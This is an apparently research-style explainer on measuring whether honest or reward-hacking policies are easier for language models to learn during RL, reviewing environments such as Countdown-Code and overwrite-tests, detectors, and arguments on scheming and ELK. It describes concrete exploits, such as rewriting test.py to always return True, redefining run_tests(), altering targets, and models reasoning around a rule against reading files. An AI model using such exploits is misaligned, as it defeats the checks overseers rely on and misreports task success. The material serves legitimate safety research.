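# Measuring whether honest or gaming policies are easier for a neural network to learn

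## What is being compared, and what "cheaper to learn" can mean

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the score used to train a machine-learning model. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score stands in for something harder to check, such as whether code works or a statement is true. The match is rarely perfect, so a network can earn a high score either by doing the task or by exploiting the scorer. AI safety researchers want to know which of these a network learns more easily, because that affects how often ordinary training will unintentionally produce the exploit.

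*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a very small task that a coding model can solve honestly or game. The model has to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It gets two Python files and can rewrite both. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and `test.py` checks the result. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 26, the model can pass the check with a correct expression, 3 × 7 + 5. It can also pass by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by replacing the check in `test.py` with a line that always returns True.

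A *policy* is the model's probability distribution over outputs for each input. The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here whether `test.py` returns True. The *gold reward* is a hidden, more trustworthy score of whether the model did the task. Khalifa and colleagues compute it by checking the expression against the original numbers and target, and they count an answer as hacking when it earns the proxy reward but not the gold reward. An *honest policy* earns its reward by doing the task as intended or, on question-answering tasks, by giving the answers it takes to be true. A *gaming policy* earns its reward by exploiting how the scorer works. Real models usually mix the two, solving some problems and tampering with others, so experimenters measure the share of outputs of each kind.

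A gap between the two scores shows that a wrong answer passed, but the model may not have gamed the check. In Countdown-Code the original check is complete, so a wrong expression passes only if the model has tampered with something. Ordinary test suites let more wrong answers through. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as a patch (a proposed code change) that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. The audit ran 873 coding sessions from the data used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, and 19.4% of them passed with a patch that failed on a case described in the bug report. Some of these are presumably plain mistakes that the tests missed. Training on them rewards the wrong behaviour either way, but anyone comparing policies needs to know how an answer passed. Experimenters can find this out with a *planted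 exploit*, a flaw they deliberately put into the scorer and whose use they can detect.

In late 2025, the US standards agency NIST defined cheating on evaluations by the evaluator's intent. A model's solution counts as cheating if it defeats what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition is practical because an experimenter can apply it without a theory of what the model understood.

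Some gaming policies are much simpler than others. A *fixed trick* is one move that works on many inputs, like overwriting `test.py`. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, and one of those judges accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer on 63% of problems. A policy that writes "{" every time doesn't need to represent the judge. Other gaming policies would contain an *evaluator model*, an internal representation of who or what scores the output and what it will accept, as distinct from what is true. Such a policy could fit each answer to the scorer. The two kinds of policy may be impossible to tell apart on a single input. If the scorer changes, a policy with an evaluator model can switch at once when given information about the new scorer, while the "{" policy keeps writing "{" until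 further training removes the behavior.

### How training changes the policy

*Supervised fine-tuning* uses example answers and no reward. The training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in an example, given the text before it. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the example more probable. It does this by gradient descent, which moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces the error. Fine-tuning can teach a behaviour that the model would almost never produce by itself, because the examples supply it.

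Reinforcement learning has no such supply and must work with what the model produces. Many of the experiments on this question use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original work, and a scorer scores each one. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change these probabilities. The original version also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, but Lyu and colleagues left this penalty out of their runs. PPO, the older method GRPO is based on, trains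 a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it therefore often runs with far more samples per prompt.

GRPO cannot reinforce an exploit until the model produces it. Within a group, answers with the same score get the same advantage, whether they pass with a correct expression or by tampering with the test. If every answer in a group fails, or every answer passes, none scores above average and the group contributes nothing to the update. On a problem that the model nearly always gets wrong, a tampered answer can be the only one in its group that passes, and so the only one reinforced.

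The two kinds of training also interact. Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning directly on eight models, and only two learned to hack; the rest got better at the arithmetic. They then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. It had sometimes cheated when it could not find an expression, and about 1.2% of the solutions were cheats because the data filter checked only the proxy reward. After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked almost never. Once reinforcement learning began, several started using the exploit within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack without the fine-tuning, ended with a hacking rate above 96%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero. In most of the larger models, fewer than 200 bad examples had created a *latent behaviour*, one that the model can nearly produce already and that a little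 more training brings out.

### Two arguments about which policy training favours

Theoretical work made this comparison before anyone had measurements like these. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, called the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond is gone. If the predictor correctly forecasts the faked picture, its computation must contain information about the tampering. The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter on cases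 simple enough for them to label with confidence.

At least two very different reporters would fit those labels. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People believe the truth in the training cases, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same error. They disagree only where tampering would fool a person, which is the case the reporter is meant to handle. The direct translator is an honest policy, and the human simulator is a gaming policy with an evaluator model, because it predicts the beliefs of the people who write the labels. If the labellers make even a few mistakes, training will favor the human simulator because it reproduces them. If they make none, the authors wrote, "It's not obvious which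 one gradient descent would find."

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers whether penalising complexity during training would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The direct translator looks simpler because it encodes only where each human concept sits in the predictor, while the human simulator has to encode a whole model of how people think about the world. But the size of the human model is fixed, and the predictor can grow. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields, and the question is how many people are in the room, the translation has to cross many layers of abstraction. According to the paper, there is no obvious upper limit on how complicated the translation might become. Once the predictor is large enough, the human simulator is the simpler of the two.

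A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. A human simulator has to do the person's inference to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can perhaps look up the answer in what the predictor has already computed. This favors honesty if the inference is hard, but gives it little advantage if the simulated person can answer the training questions with little computation. Christiano and colleagues found this objection less damaging than their others, and thought that a clever training set might get around it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. A human simulator could satisfy that too, by using the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations consistent with the video. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, this strategy is also simpler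 and faster than translating.

These are arguments about the worst case. The report's method is a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other needs only to describe a possible world where it fails. If the second side succeeds, it shows that the human simulator could be easier to learn in some network, but it gives no estimate of how often that happens or whether it happens in any existing network.

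*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) did attempt estimates. It is about *schemers*, models that understand the process training them and aim for high reward to gain power later. One argument that training might produce schemers appeals to simplicity. Many long-term goals would give a model reason to scheme, so training could settle on whichever is easiest to encode, while a model that simply cares about the task needs a goal that matches the task. Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of "simple". *Re-writing simplicity* is how long the network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* is how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He relies mainly on parameter simplicity, because training certainly has to work within a limited number of parameters.

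Carlsmith weighs a schemer's possible advantage in simplicity against its disadvantage in speed. A schemer has to reason from its distant goal back to the need for good scores, and has to keep checking whether the moment to defect has come. Deception in general takes extra work, as when a murderer has to invent an account of the evening and keep it consistent, while an innocent witness can just recall it. If at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts like honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 of them, each takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the network. A simpler goal should save no more than that. It may save far less, because a capable model represents honesty anyway and needs extra parameters only to make it the goal, at most 50 by another of Carlsmith's toy calculations. If the schemer's extra reasoning uses ten of the 10,000 serial steps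 available per input, it loses 0.1% of its computation. As a share of the whole, that is a thousand times the million parameters a simpler goal might save.

Carlsmith rightly calls this calculation "very initial and hazy". He notes that it may not apply to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel or store its conclusion in memory. The comparison also requires a way to convert between parameters and computation, which he asks readers who know more about real architectures to supply. It also differs from a comparison between honest and gaming policies. A schemer may do its task perfectly well during training, and some of the models he compares it with are themselves gaming policies, because they pursue reward for its own sake. His figures concern the extra resources needed for one elaborate kind of gaming. A fixed trick like the lone "{" doesn't need those resources because it involves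 no such reasoning.

### Four costs

"Cheaper" has had several meanings. Christiano and colleagues considered how much it takes to specify a policy and how much it takes to compute it, and Carlsmith weighed these against each other. The experimental literature also considers search. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that recent work links the choice of exploit to the exploit's complexity relative to the honest strategy and to the agent's ability to search. It helps to distinguish four costs. For each, the *cost gap* is the difference between the honest policy's cost and the gaming policy's cost, measured in that cost's own unit.

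*Finding* is the amount of sampling needed to produce the behaviour by chance. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the model's outputs before training (its *propensity*) and the scorer accepts it with probability a, the first rewarded example takes 1/(p × a) samples on average. This number can be large. When Lyu and colleagues sampled their base model, 19 of 174,760 responses (about one in 9,200) fell into any of fourteen known families of exploit. That rate doesn't account for whether a judge would accept them.

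*Reinforcing* is how much training it takes to make a behaviour common once it has turned up and earned reward. It is counted in rewarded samples, or training steps, up to *onset*, the first step at which the behaviour passes a threshold fixed in advance. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues that ended in exploitation, onset came after 234 to 804 rewarded exploit responses. They had first raised the propensities by fine-tuning, because at the natural rate exploitation did not take hold within 300 steps. A behaviour that is easy to find can still be slow to become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with loopholes and found that a policy with a higher starting rate of hacking sometimes took longer to reach the point where half its outputs were hacks. That point also shifted with the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and the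 order of the problems, and it varied by chance between repeats of the same run.

*Holding* is the information, or the change in parameters, that the network needs in order to contain the policy. The arguments about simplicity concern this quantity. Experimenters can study it with small fine-tuning sets, for instance by computing the excess description length, the number of bits a model absorbs from a set of examples. This quantity is a poor guide to learning speed unless one also knows how much each training step contributes. Carlsmith illustrates the conversion with invented figures: if there were 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming one, and each step of gradient descent at least halved the number of goals remaining, a hundred extra steps would make up the difference. A network can also learn one solution first and move to a more compact one much later, as in grokking.

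*Running* is the computation that the policy uses for each output, measured in tokens or serial steps through the network. It affects training only where something limits computation, such as a length cap, a time penalty or a network too shallow for the reasoning. Carlsmith therefore suggests putting models under time pressure to make schemers less likely.

| Cost | Unit | Experiment that estimates it |
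|---|---|---|
| Finding | Sampled outputs up to the first rewarded one | Sample the starting policy many times; count the behaviour and test how often the scorer accepts it |
| Reinforcing | Rewarded samples or training steps up to onset | Train against the flawed scorer and measure the behaviour at regular intervals |
| Holding | Bits, or size of the parameter change | Fine-tune on example sets of increasing size and record how fast the prediction error falls |
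| Running | Tokens or serial steps per output | Count what each policy spends, or cap it and see which policy still earns reward |

In this invented example, an honest policy is easier to find and run, but a gaming policy is easier to reinforce and store. A model trains on hard programming problems, which its honest policy solves. Its gaming policy reasons at length about which inputs the tests will try, then writes a program that returns the right values for only those inputs. At the start of training, one sample in 50 is an honest success and one in 5,000 is a gaming success, so honest successes are 100 times as common. The honest policy needs 20,000 rewarded samples to account for half of the outputs, because a solution to one problem helps only a little with the next. The gaming policy needs 500, because the same procedure works on every problem. Storing the honest policy takes 80,000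 bits, and storing the gaming policy takes 2,000. An honest answer takes 600 tokens, and a gaming answer takes 1,500.

Which policy takes over first depends on both how often training samples it and how many rewards it needs. With 256 samples per training step, and assuming the starting rates stay constant, the honest policy earns about five rewards a step and reaches the 20,000 it needs after about 3,900 steps. The gaming policy earns about one reward every twenty steps and needs about 9,800 steps to reach 500. If a few bad examples slip into an earlier round of fine-tuning and raise the gaming rate to one in 500, the gaming policy reaches 500 rewards in about 980 steps, well before the honest policy reaches 20,000, although the gaming policy's reward, procedure and length are unchanged. If the developer also caps answers at 1,000 tokens, the gaming policy never finishes its reasoning and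 earns no reward.

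## Building an environment in which both policies can earn the reward

To measure how hard each policy is to find and reinforce, an experimenter needs a training environment in which honest work and an exploit earn the same reward but leave different traces. Building one takes five steps: choose a task with a checkable gold answer, plant one exploit, keep the gold score out of training, write detectors for the exploit, and check the detectors by hand. Most of the practical experience comes from two open-source environments, Countdown-Code and overwrite-tests. Countdown-Code is the arithmetic task with an editable test file. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) built the overwrite-tests environment from LeetCode programming problems in *Steering RL Training*.

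### Choosing the task and planting the exploit

The gold check has to be practical to run on every output. Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because a program can check an expression exactly. Ordinary mathematics training didn't suit them because comparing a final answer with the known one leaves almost nothing to exploit. In large software projects, judging what a model did takes a lot of resources. Programming problems are a compromise, and Wong and colleagues use each problem's full test suite as the gold check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, holds out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and never tells the agent about them. Outside code, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) offers a medical chat environment that a model can game through sycophancy.

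Gold checks have bugs too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model wrote extra tests to close gaps in existing suites, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix. Some had a wrong import path, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. Wong and colleagues ran a known correct solution through the gold check for every problem and dropped the problems where it failed, a precaution worth copying. They also kept only medium and hard problems and removed any training problem that the model already solved in all 16 attempts, because otherwise the exploit would have taken too long to appear. This filter also lowers the honest policy's starting success rate, so the measured gap in learning difficulty is specific to that mix of problems.

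The overwrite-tests exploit relies on the order in which code runs. The grader defines a function called `run_tests()` that holds the test cases, runs the model's answer, and then calls the function. If the answer contains its own `run_tests()`, that version replaces the grader's. The prompt includes the problem, a few examples, some starter code, and a note that `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. It doesn't include the fact that the model can redefine the function. Before training, Qwen3-4B used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of its outputs.

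The Countdown-Code prompt reveals much more. It shows the model all of `test.py`, asks for edited versions of both files and states that reward depends on the test passing. A model could reasonably take this as permission to edit the test. Wong and colleagues tried to avoid such confusion, so unlike some earlier studies, they did not supply wrong tests or hint at wrong answers. They also tried a prompt that explained how `run_tests()` checks cases and raises an error when one fails. The model still learned the exploit with this wording, but its hacking rate was only about 21%. Wong and colleagues ran this variant once, so the lower rate could be due to the wording or to chance.

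It is better to plant only one exploit, because one exploit can be easier to learn than another. Countdown-Code allows several, and the models trained on it used different ones. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number in every hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had first trained on o4-mini's solutions, rewrote the test function in almost every hack. A single hacking rate doesn't show this difference. Counts for separate exploits can also overlap, because a model can use both in the same run. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a hidden solution and readable held-out tests in command-line tasks. Under one of its prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol hacked in 5 of 87 runs. It read the tests in all five and the solution in four, so adding the counts would give nine hacks instead of five.

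The honest and gaming policies should also earn the same reward. If the exploit earned more, a faster rise in hacking could just reflect the larger reward. In the environments Deng and colleagues use, code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the flawed check.

### Hiding the gold score and detecting the exploit

The experimenter computes the gold score for every output but keeps it out of the reward. The score can still leak into training by other routes, such as filtering the data or choosing which checkpoint to keep. Khalifa and colleagues used it to remove every cheat from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems by the end. Filtering the data once, before reinforcement learning, was enough to remove the effect under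 study.

The most dependable detectors are simple programs. In Countdown-Code, a wrong expression can pass only through tampering, so comparing the returned files with the originals finds every hack. Roth, Samanta and colleagues generalise this idea in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). They wrap text games in a mock file system, plant an opportunity to hack, such as a file containing the answer, and write a function that returns 1 whenever the agent's action triggers the hack. Their rule for the answer file flags any read, even if the agent doesn't use the answer.

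The experimenter has to decide beforehand exactly what a rule like this forbids. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the files in an admin folder. After running a solution script from that folder, it reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but perhaps not running them.

Language models make weaker detectors. Wong and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, and its accuracy at identifying hacks fell from 67% on held-out data to about 50% during training. It did especially badly on long answers. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a verifier that accepted any negative number. The models learned to reason normally and add a minus sign at the end. In a coding version with the solution leaked in the prompt, a 32-billion-parameter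 model that read the reasoning had an F1 score below 0.1 at detecting hacks, where 1 means no misses or false alarms.

To audit the detector, people label a random sample of outputs without seeing the detector's labels, and the experimenter compares the two sets. Raw agreement can mislead when hacks are rare, because a detector that never flags anything will still agree with people on most outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. When Khalifa and colleagues checked a language-model judge against human labels, raw agreement on LeetCode problems was 97% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before they trained it, but kappa was only 0.65. Across all their checkpoints, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, which is good enough to show a large rise in hacking but probably not to detect when hacking first appears.

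### What models learned in the two environments

Khalifa and colleagues trained their eight models, all Qwen or Llama with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 Countdown problems, sampling eight answers to each. The reward combined passing `test.py` with a basic reward for correct formatting. The two models that learned to hack without prior fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, stopped improving at the real task when hacking rose sharply. The gold score fell for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hacked after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, so the exploit replaced honest solutions they had been producing. Li, Wang and colleagues later reran the environment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026). After 32 steps, a quarter of its outputs were hacks, and most of these again replaced the target.

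The fine-tuning data contained 1.2% cheats by accident, so Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share deliberately. They made sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats and trained three small models on them. Hacking began latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with any of the three sets, while Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly 45–52% with the others.

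They attribute this to the share of cheats, because the size of the set didn't change. But the number of cheats rose along with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400, so this experiment can't separate the two. Their earlier result suggests that the share does matter. Llama-3.2-3B hacked in less than 20% of its outputs after training on the original data, which held about 187 cheats among 15,599 examples, and in about 80% after training on 200 cheats among 2,000 examples. The number of cheats is nearly the same in both sets, although the sets also differ in total size.

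In the overwrite-tests environment, training lasted 200 steps with 256 answers per step, 16 for each problem. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacked once hacks outnumbered correct answers in a training step. Without countermeasures, every run met this criterion within about 80 to 100 steps. Some answers defined a `run_tests()` that returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some wrote wrong test cases to match a wrong solution. For the final evaluation, the prompt used one of ten similar function names, so that a model could not succeed just by memorising "run_tests". Models trained with the flaw hacked in 79% of outputs, compared with about 0% for models trained without it.

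Differences between seeds (repeats of a run with different random numbers) mattered when Wong and colleagues tested countermeasures. In one test, they penalised outputs flagged by a detector whose accuracy they had set to 90% by flipping some of its labels. The hacking rate averaged 15% over three runs, and the exploit took over in one of them. Across their experiments, most runs either stayed free of hacking or reached a hacking rate of 40–60%, so an average of 15% doesn't describe a typical run. Three seeds can show that a model can learn an exploit, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will.

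### Which outputs count as hacks

Many outputs contain both a correct solution and an exploit, and papers classify them differently. The models that Wong and colleagues trained redefined the test function in about 93% of outputs, including 14% in which the solution was also correct. The 79% figure excludes that 14%. Deng and colleagues count a working solution with a harmful `run_tests()` as a hack, so their rule would give the same models a higher hacking rate. Khalifa and colleagues would count it as correct, because their definition of a hack requires the gold check to fail.

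An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers in an environment where it can edit the tests and the tests miss a few bugs. Of these answers, 200 solve the problem honestly, 100 solve it but also tamper with the tests, and 300 pass only by tampering. Another 50 tamper but still fail, 50 are honest code with a bug that the tests miss, and 300 fail without tampering.

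| Rule for counting a hack | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the proxy check, fails the gold check | 350 of 1,000 | 35% |
| As above, and the detector finds tampering | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Any tampering in an output that earns reward | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Any tampering, successful or not | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Passes only by tampering, as a share of outputs that pass | 300 of 650 | 46% |

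The third rule is the best fit for measuring the harm from reinforcing an exploit. An answer that solves the problem and also overwrites the tests earns full reward, so training reinforces the overwriting too. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed every strict hack from the training updates but left in correct answers that redefined `run_tests()`. Attempts to overwrite the function kept increasing, and strict hacking rose slowly to 0.9%.

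Failed attempts matter when measuring how hard the exploit is to find, because they show that the model is already trying it, even though they earn no reward. If the propensity p includes failed attempts, the acceptance rate a accounts for how often an attempt works.

Honest code with bugs is the hardest case to label. Khalifa and colleagues met this problem when they tested their trained models on ordinary programming problems, with up to three visible tests and the rest hidden. One program added up time intervals but handled overlaps wrongly, and it passed the visible tests because their intervals didn't overlap. They didn't count this as a hack. They did count a program that was supposed to find a number's largest divisor other than the number itself but returned 1 every time, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass.

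For a similar environment, Deng and colleagues use a strict rule instead of a judge. An answer counts as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the other tests. This keeps most buggy programs out of the hack count, but it can miss real exploits. The program that always returns 1 is right for every prime, so it would not count as a hack if even one hidden test used a prime.

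Wang and colleagues label outputs by changing the environment and checking whether the answer still succeeds. If the flaw is in the verifier, they rescore the same answer with a verifier without the flaw. If the flaw is a leaked answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, they replace it with a wrong answer and check whether the model fails. This catches a model that copies the leaked answer and then writes a plausible derivation. However, the model has to answer again, so this test shows how it behaves on that problem but can't prove how it arrived at the original answer.

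The denominator and the sampling settings also affect the rate. On the ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues divide by the number of outputs that pass the visible tests, since a model that fails everything would otherwise look honest. This works well for comparing models of different ability, but the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step depends on their share of all outputs. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of outputs when it always chose the most likely next token and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Reinforcement learning uses random sampling, so 85.0% is closer to what the model produces in training. The safest approach is to record whether each output passed the proxy check, whether it passed the gold check, and whether it tampered, because most of these rates can then be computed later.

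### Three versions of the same environment

When both policies can earn the reward, a training run shows which one the network ends up using, but not how long it would have taken to learn either one alone. To measure that, the experimenter needs two more versions of the environment, one with the flaw patched so that only honest work earns the reward, and one with tests that are impossible to pass honestly, so that only the exploit does.

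The reason is how GRPO computes advantages. Li and colleagues show that if k of the K answers in a group earn the full reward and the rest earn the same lower one, each fully rewarded answer has an advantage of √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)). In a group of 16, that advantage is 3.75 when one answer is fully rewarded, 0.97 when eight are, and 0.25 when fifteen are. If only one policy can earn the full reward, k counts only that policy's successes. If both can, honest successes and exploits in the same group lower each other's advantages. A model that already solves most problems may therefore be slow to learn an exploit that it would learn quickly if only the exploit earned the full reward.

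Suppose the exploit reaches onset after 60 steps when only it earns the reward, and honest work reaches its threshold after 150 steps in the patched version. The exploit then takes 90 fewer steps to learn. If it needs 140 steps when both policies earn the reward, competition from honest work has delayed it by 80 steps. Even the step counts measured with only one policy rewarded depend somewhat on the other policy, because a model that starts out behaving honestly has to unlearn that behaviour before an exploit can take over.

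Several studies have run two of the three versions. Wong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both trained models with and without the flaw. Wong and colleagues also left the evaluation function out of the prompt in the version without the flaw, so their two versions differed in both the prompt and the flaw. To measure how hard each policy is to learn, it would be better to keep the prompt the same and only stop the model's function from replacing the grader's.

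Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in an environment where honest work can't earn the reward. The environment builds on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which any pass is evidence of a hack, and contains 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases. A model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by hardcoding the expected values. Some runs never learned to hack, and those that did were hacking nearly 100% of the time within 24 steps. The prompt describes both exploits with examples, so the model barely has to search for them, and the result is better evidence of how easily hacks are reinforced than of how easily they are found. They ran four or five repeats per condition and trained control models on a version with the exploits patched. Such a control measures how hard honest work is to learn only if its tests are also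 correct, since otherwise nothing can pass.

None of these studies ran all three versions, so the full design combines parts of them. Roth and colleagues report a hack-free win rate, the share of games an agent wins among those in which it didn't hack, but this can't replace running the patched version. Most of their models hacked more often on harder games, so the games without hacks were probably easier than average.

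Both open-source environments could support the full design without the visibly wrong tests that Wong and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the overwrite-tests environment, the model never sees the full test suite, so an experimenter could replace it with tests that no program can pass and leave the prompt unchanged. In Countdown-Code, the experimenter could have a program try every possible expression, then pick targets that the given numbers can't reach. All three versions should use the same starting model, reward size and training settings, and each should be run with several seeds.

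## Varying the difficulty of the exploit and of the honest task

In one environment, an experimenter can measure the gap in learning difficulty between honest and gaming policies for only one exploit and one task. To learn what the gap depends on, they can change five settings: how often the model produces the exploit before training, how hard the exploit is to produce, how much reward it earns, how hard the honest task is, and whether honest work earns its reward in steps or all at once. Changing one setting often changes another by accident, so much of the design work is finding ways to vary each one separately.

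*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows why these settings should matter. In its simplified setting, a policy picks one output from a finite list, and each output has a logit, a number that determines its probability. If the outputs share no features, training changes an output's logit at the rate π(r − V), where π is the output's current probability, r is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward. A rare exploit is therefore learned slowly at first, because its π is small. The exploit is learned faster if its payoff r is larger, and more slowly if the model already does well on the honest task, because V is then high. The formula assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, so it predicts the direction of an effect better than the number of training steps.

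### How often the exploit appears at the start

The cheapest test of starting frequency is in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power for training. In its environment, backdoor-ifeval, a model must write a short piece of prose that follows rules such as "no commas" or "exactly five sentences". Programs check the rules and produce a visible score. A hidden score is 1 if the text contains a planted word, such as "silver", which the prompt never mentions. The reward is (1 − w) × visible + w × hidden, where w is the weight on the planted word. Detection is exact because the word is either there or not. A run of 100 training steps on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

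To vary the frequency, Prime Intellect dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Planted word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
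| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are learned slowly but are never safe. The table doesn't show this for all rare exploits, because even its rarest word appeared about once in 640 stories. The overwrite-tests exploit and the exploits that Lyu and colleagues counted were both rarer than that at the start.

The post also describes the relationship as flattening below a frequency of about 1%, but in its results the number of steps rises faster as the words get rarer. "Midnight" is five times rarer than "forgotten" and took 7 more steps. "Copper" is five times rarer than "midnight" and took 27 more. "Tuesday" is half as frequent as "copper" and took at least 55 more. If the batch size of 128 counts stories, "midnight" appeared about twice per step at first and "Tuesday" about once every five steps, so for much of the run most batches had no example of the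 rarest word.

The results for the rarest words in the table are unreliable for two reasons. First, all six percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, which would mean that the three rarest words appeared in only one, two and three stories. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so "Tuesday" might not be the rarest of the three. Second, some words suit the story better than others. "Copper" fits easily, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Rewarding "Tuesday" pushed the model towards a different kind of story, with the share containing "iron" rising by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12 percentage points. "Tuesday" was therefore harder to produce as well as rarer, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It would be cleaner to keep one exploit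 and set its frequency with a little fine-tuning beforehand, as Lyu and colleagues did.

### How hard the exploit is to produce, and how much it pays

Wang and colleagues made an exploit harder to produce while keeping the exploit itself the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer, either plainly or as a small calculation, so that 12 became 3 × 3 + 3. With the plain answer in the prompt, the model reached nearly full reward within a few steps. Each extra stage of calculation, up to three, slowed the rise, but every version ended close to full reward. Part of the delay is presumably because a model that has to compute the hint gets it wrong more often at first, so the exploit earns reward less often.

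CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) separates the discovery of an exploit from its spread. In rubric-based RL, a language model judge scores each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. CHERRL's developers added a known bias to this judge, so the proxy reward is the clean rubric score plus a bonus, α × b, where b measures how strongly the answer shows a chosen pattern and α sets the maximum bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The four patterns were a favoured word or phrase ("empower" or "feel free"), a friendly closing tone, a rigid three-part format, and self-praise, such as a closing note that the answer meets every requirement.

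Six of the eight combinations led to hacking. The developers marked the onset of hacking as the point where the proxy score had diverged from the clean score and the pattern had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Planted pattern | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured wording | step 116 | step 91 |
| Friendly closing tone | no hacking | step 68 |
| Three-part format | step 301 | no hacking |
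| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

The friendly-tone exploit appeared earliest of all on medical questions and never appeared on instruction-following. The bonus had the same form in both cases, but a reassuring closing line is common in medical advice and rare in answers to technical instructions. An exploit's difficulty therefore depends on what the model would normally write for the task as well as on the exploit itself.

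*Discoverability* is how soon training picks up the pattern. CHERRL's developers link it to an odds ratio, which is the odds that an answer does well on the task if it contains the pattern, divided by the odds if it doesn't. This is plausible because if good answers already tend to contain the pattern, the clean part of the reward reinforces it even without the bonus, whereas if the pattern makes answers worse, the bonus has to outweigh the lost reward.

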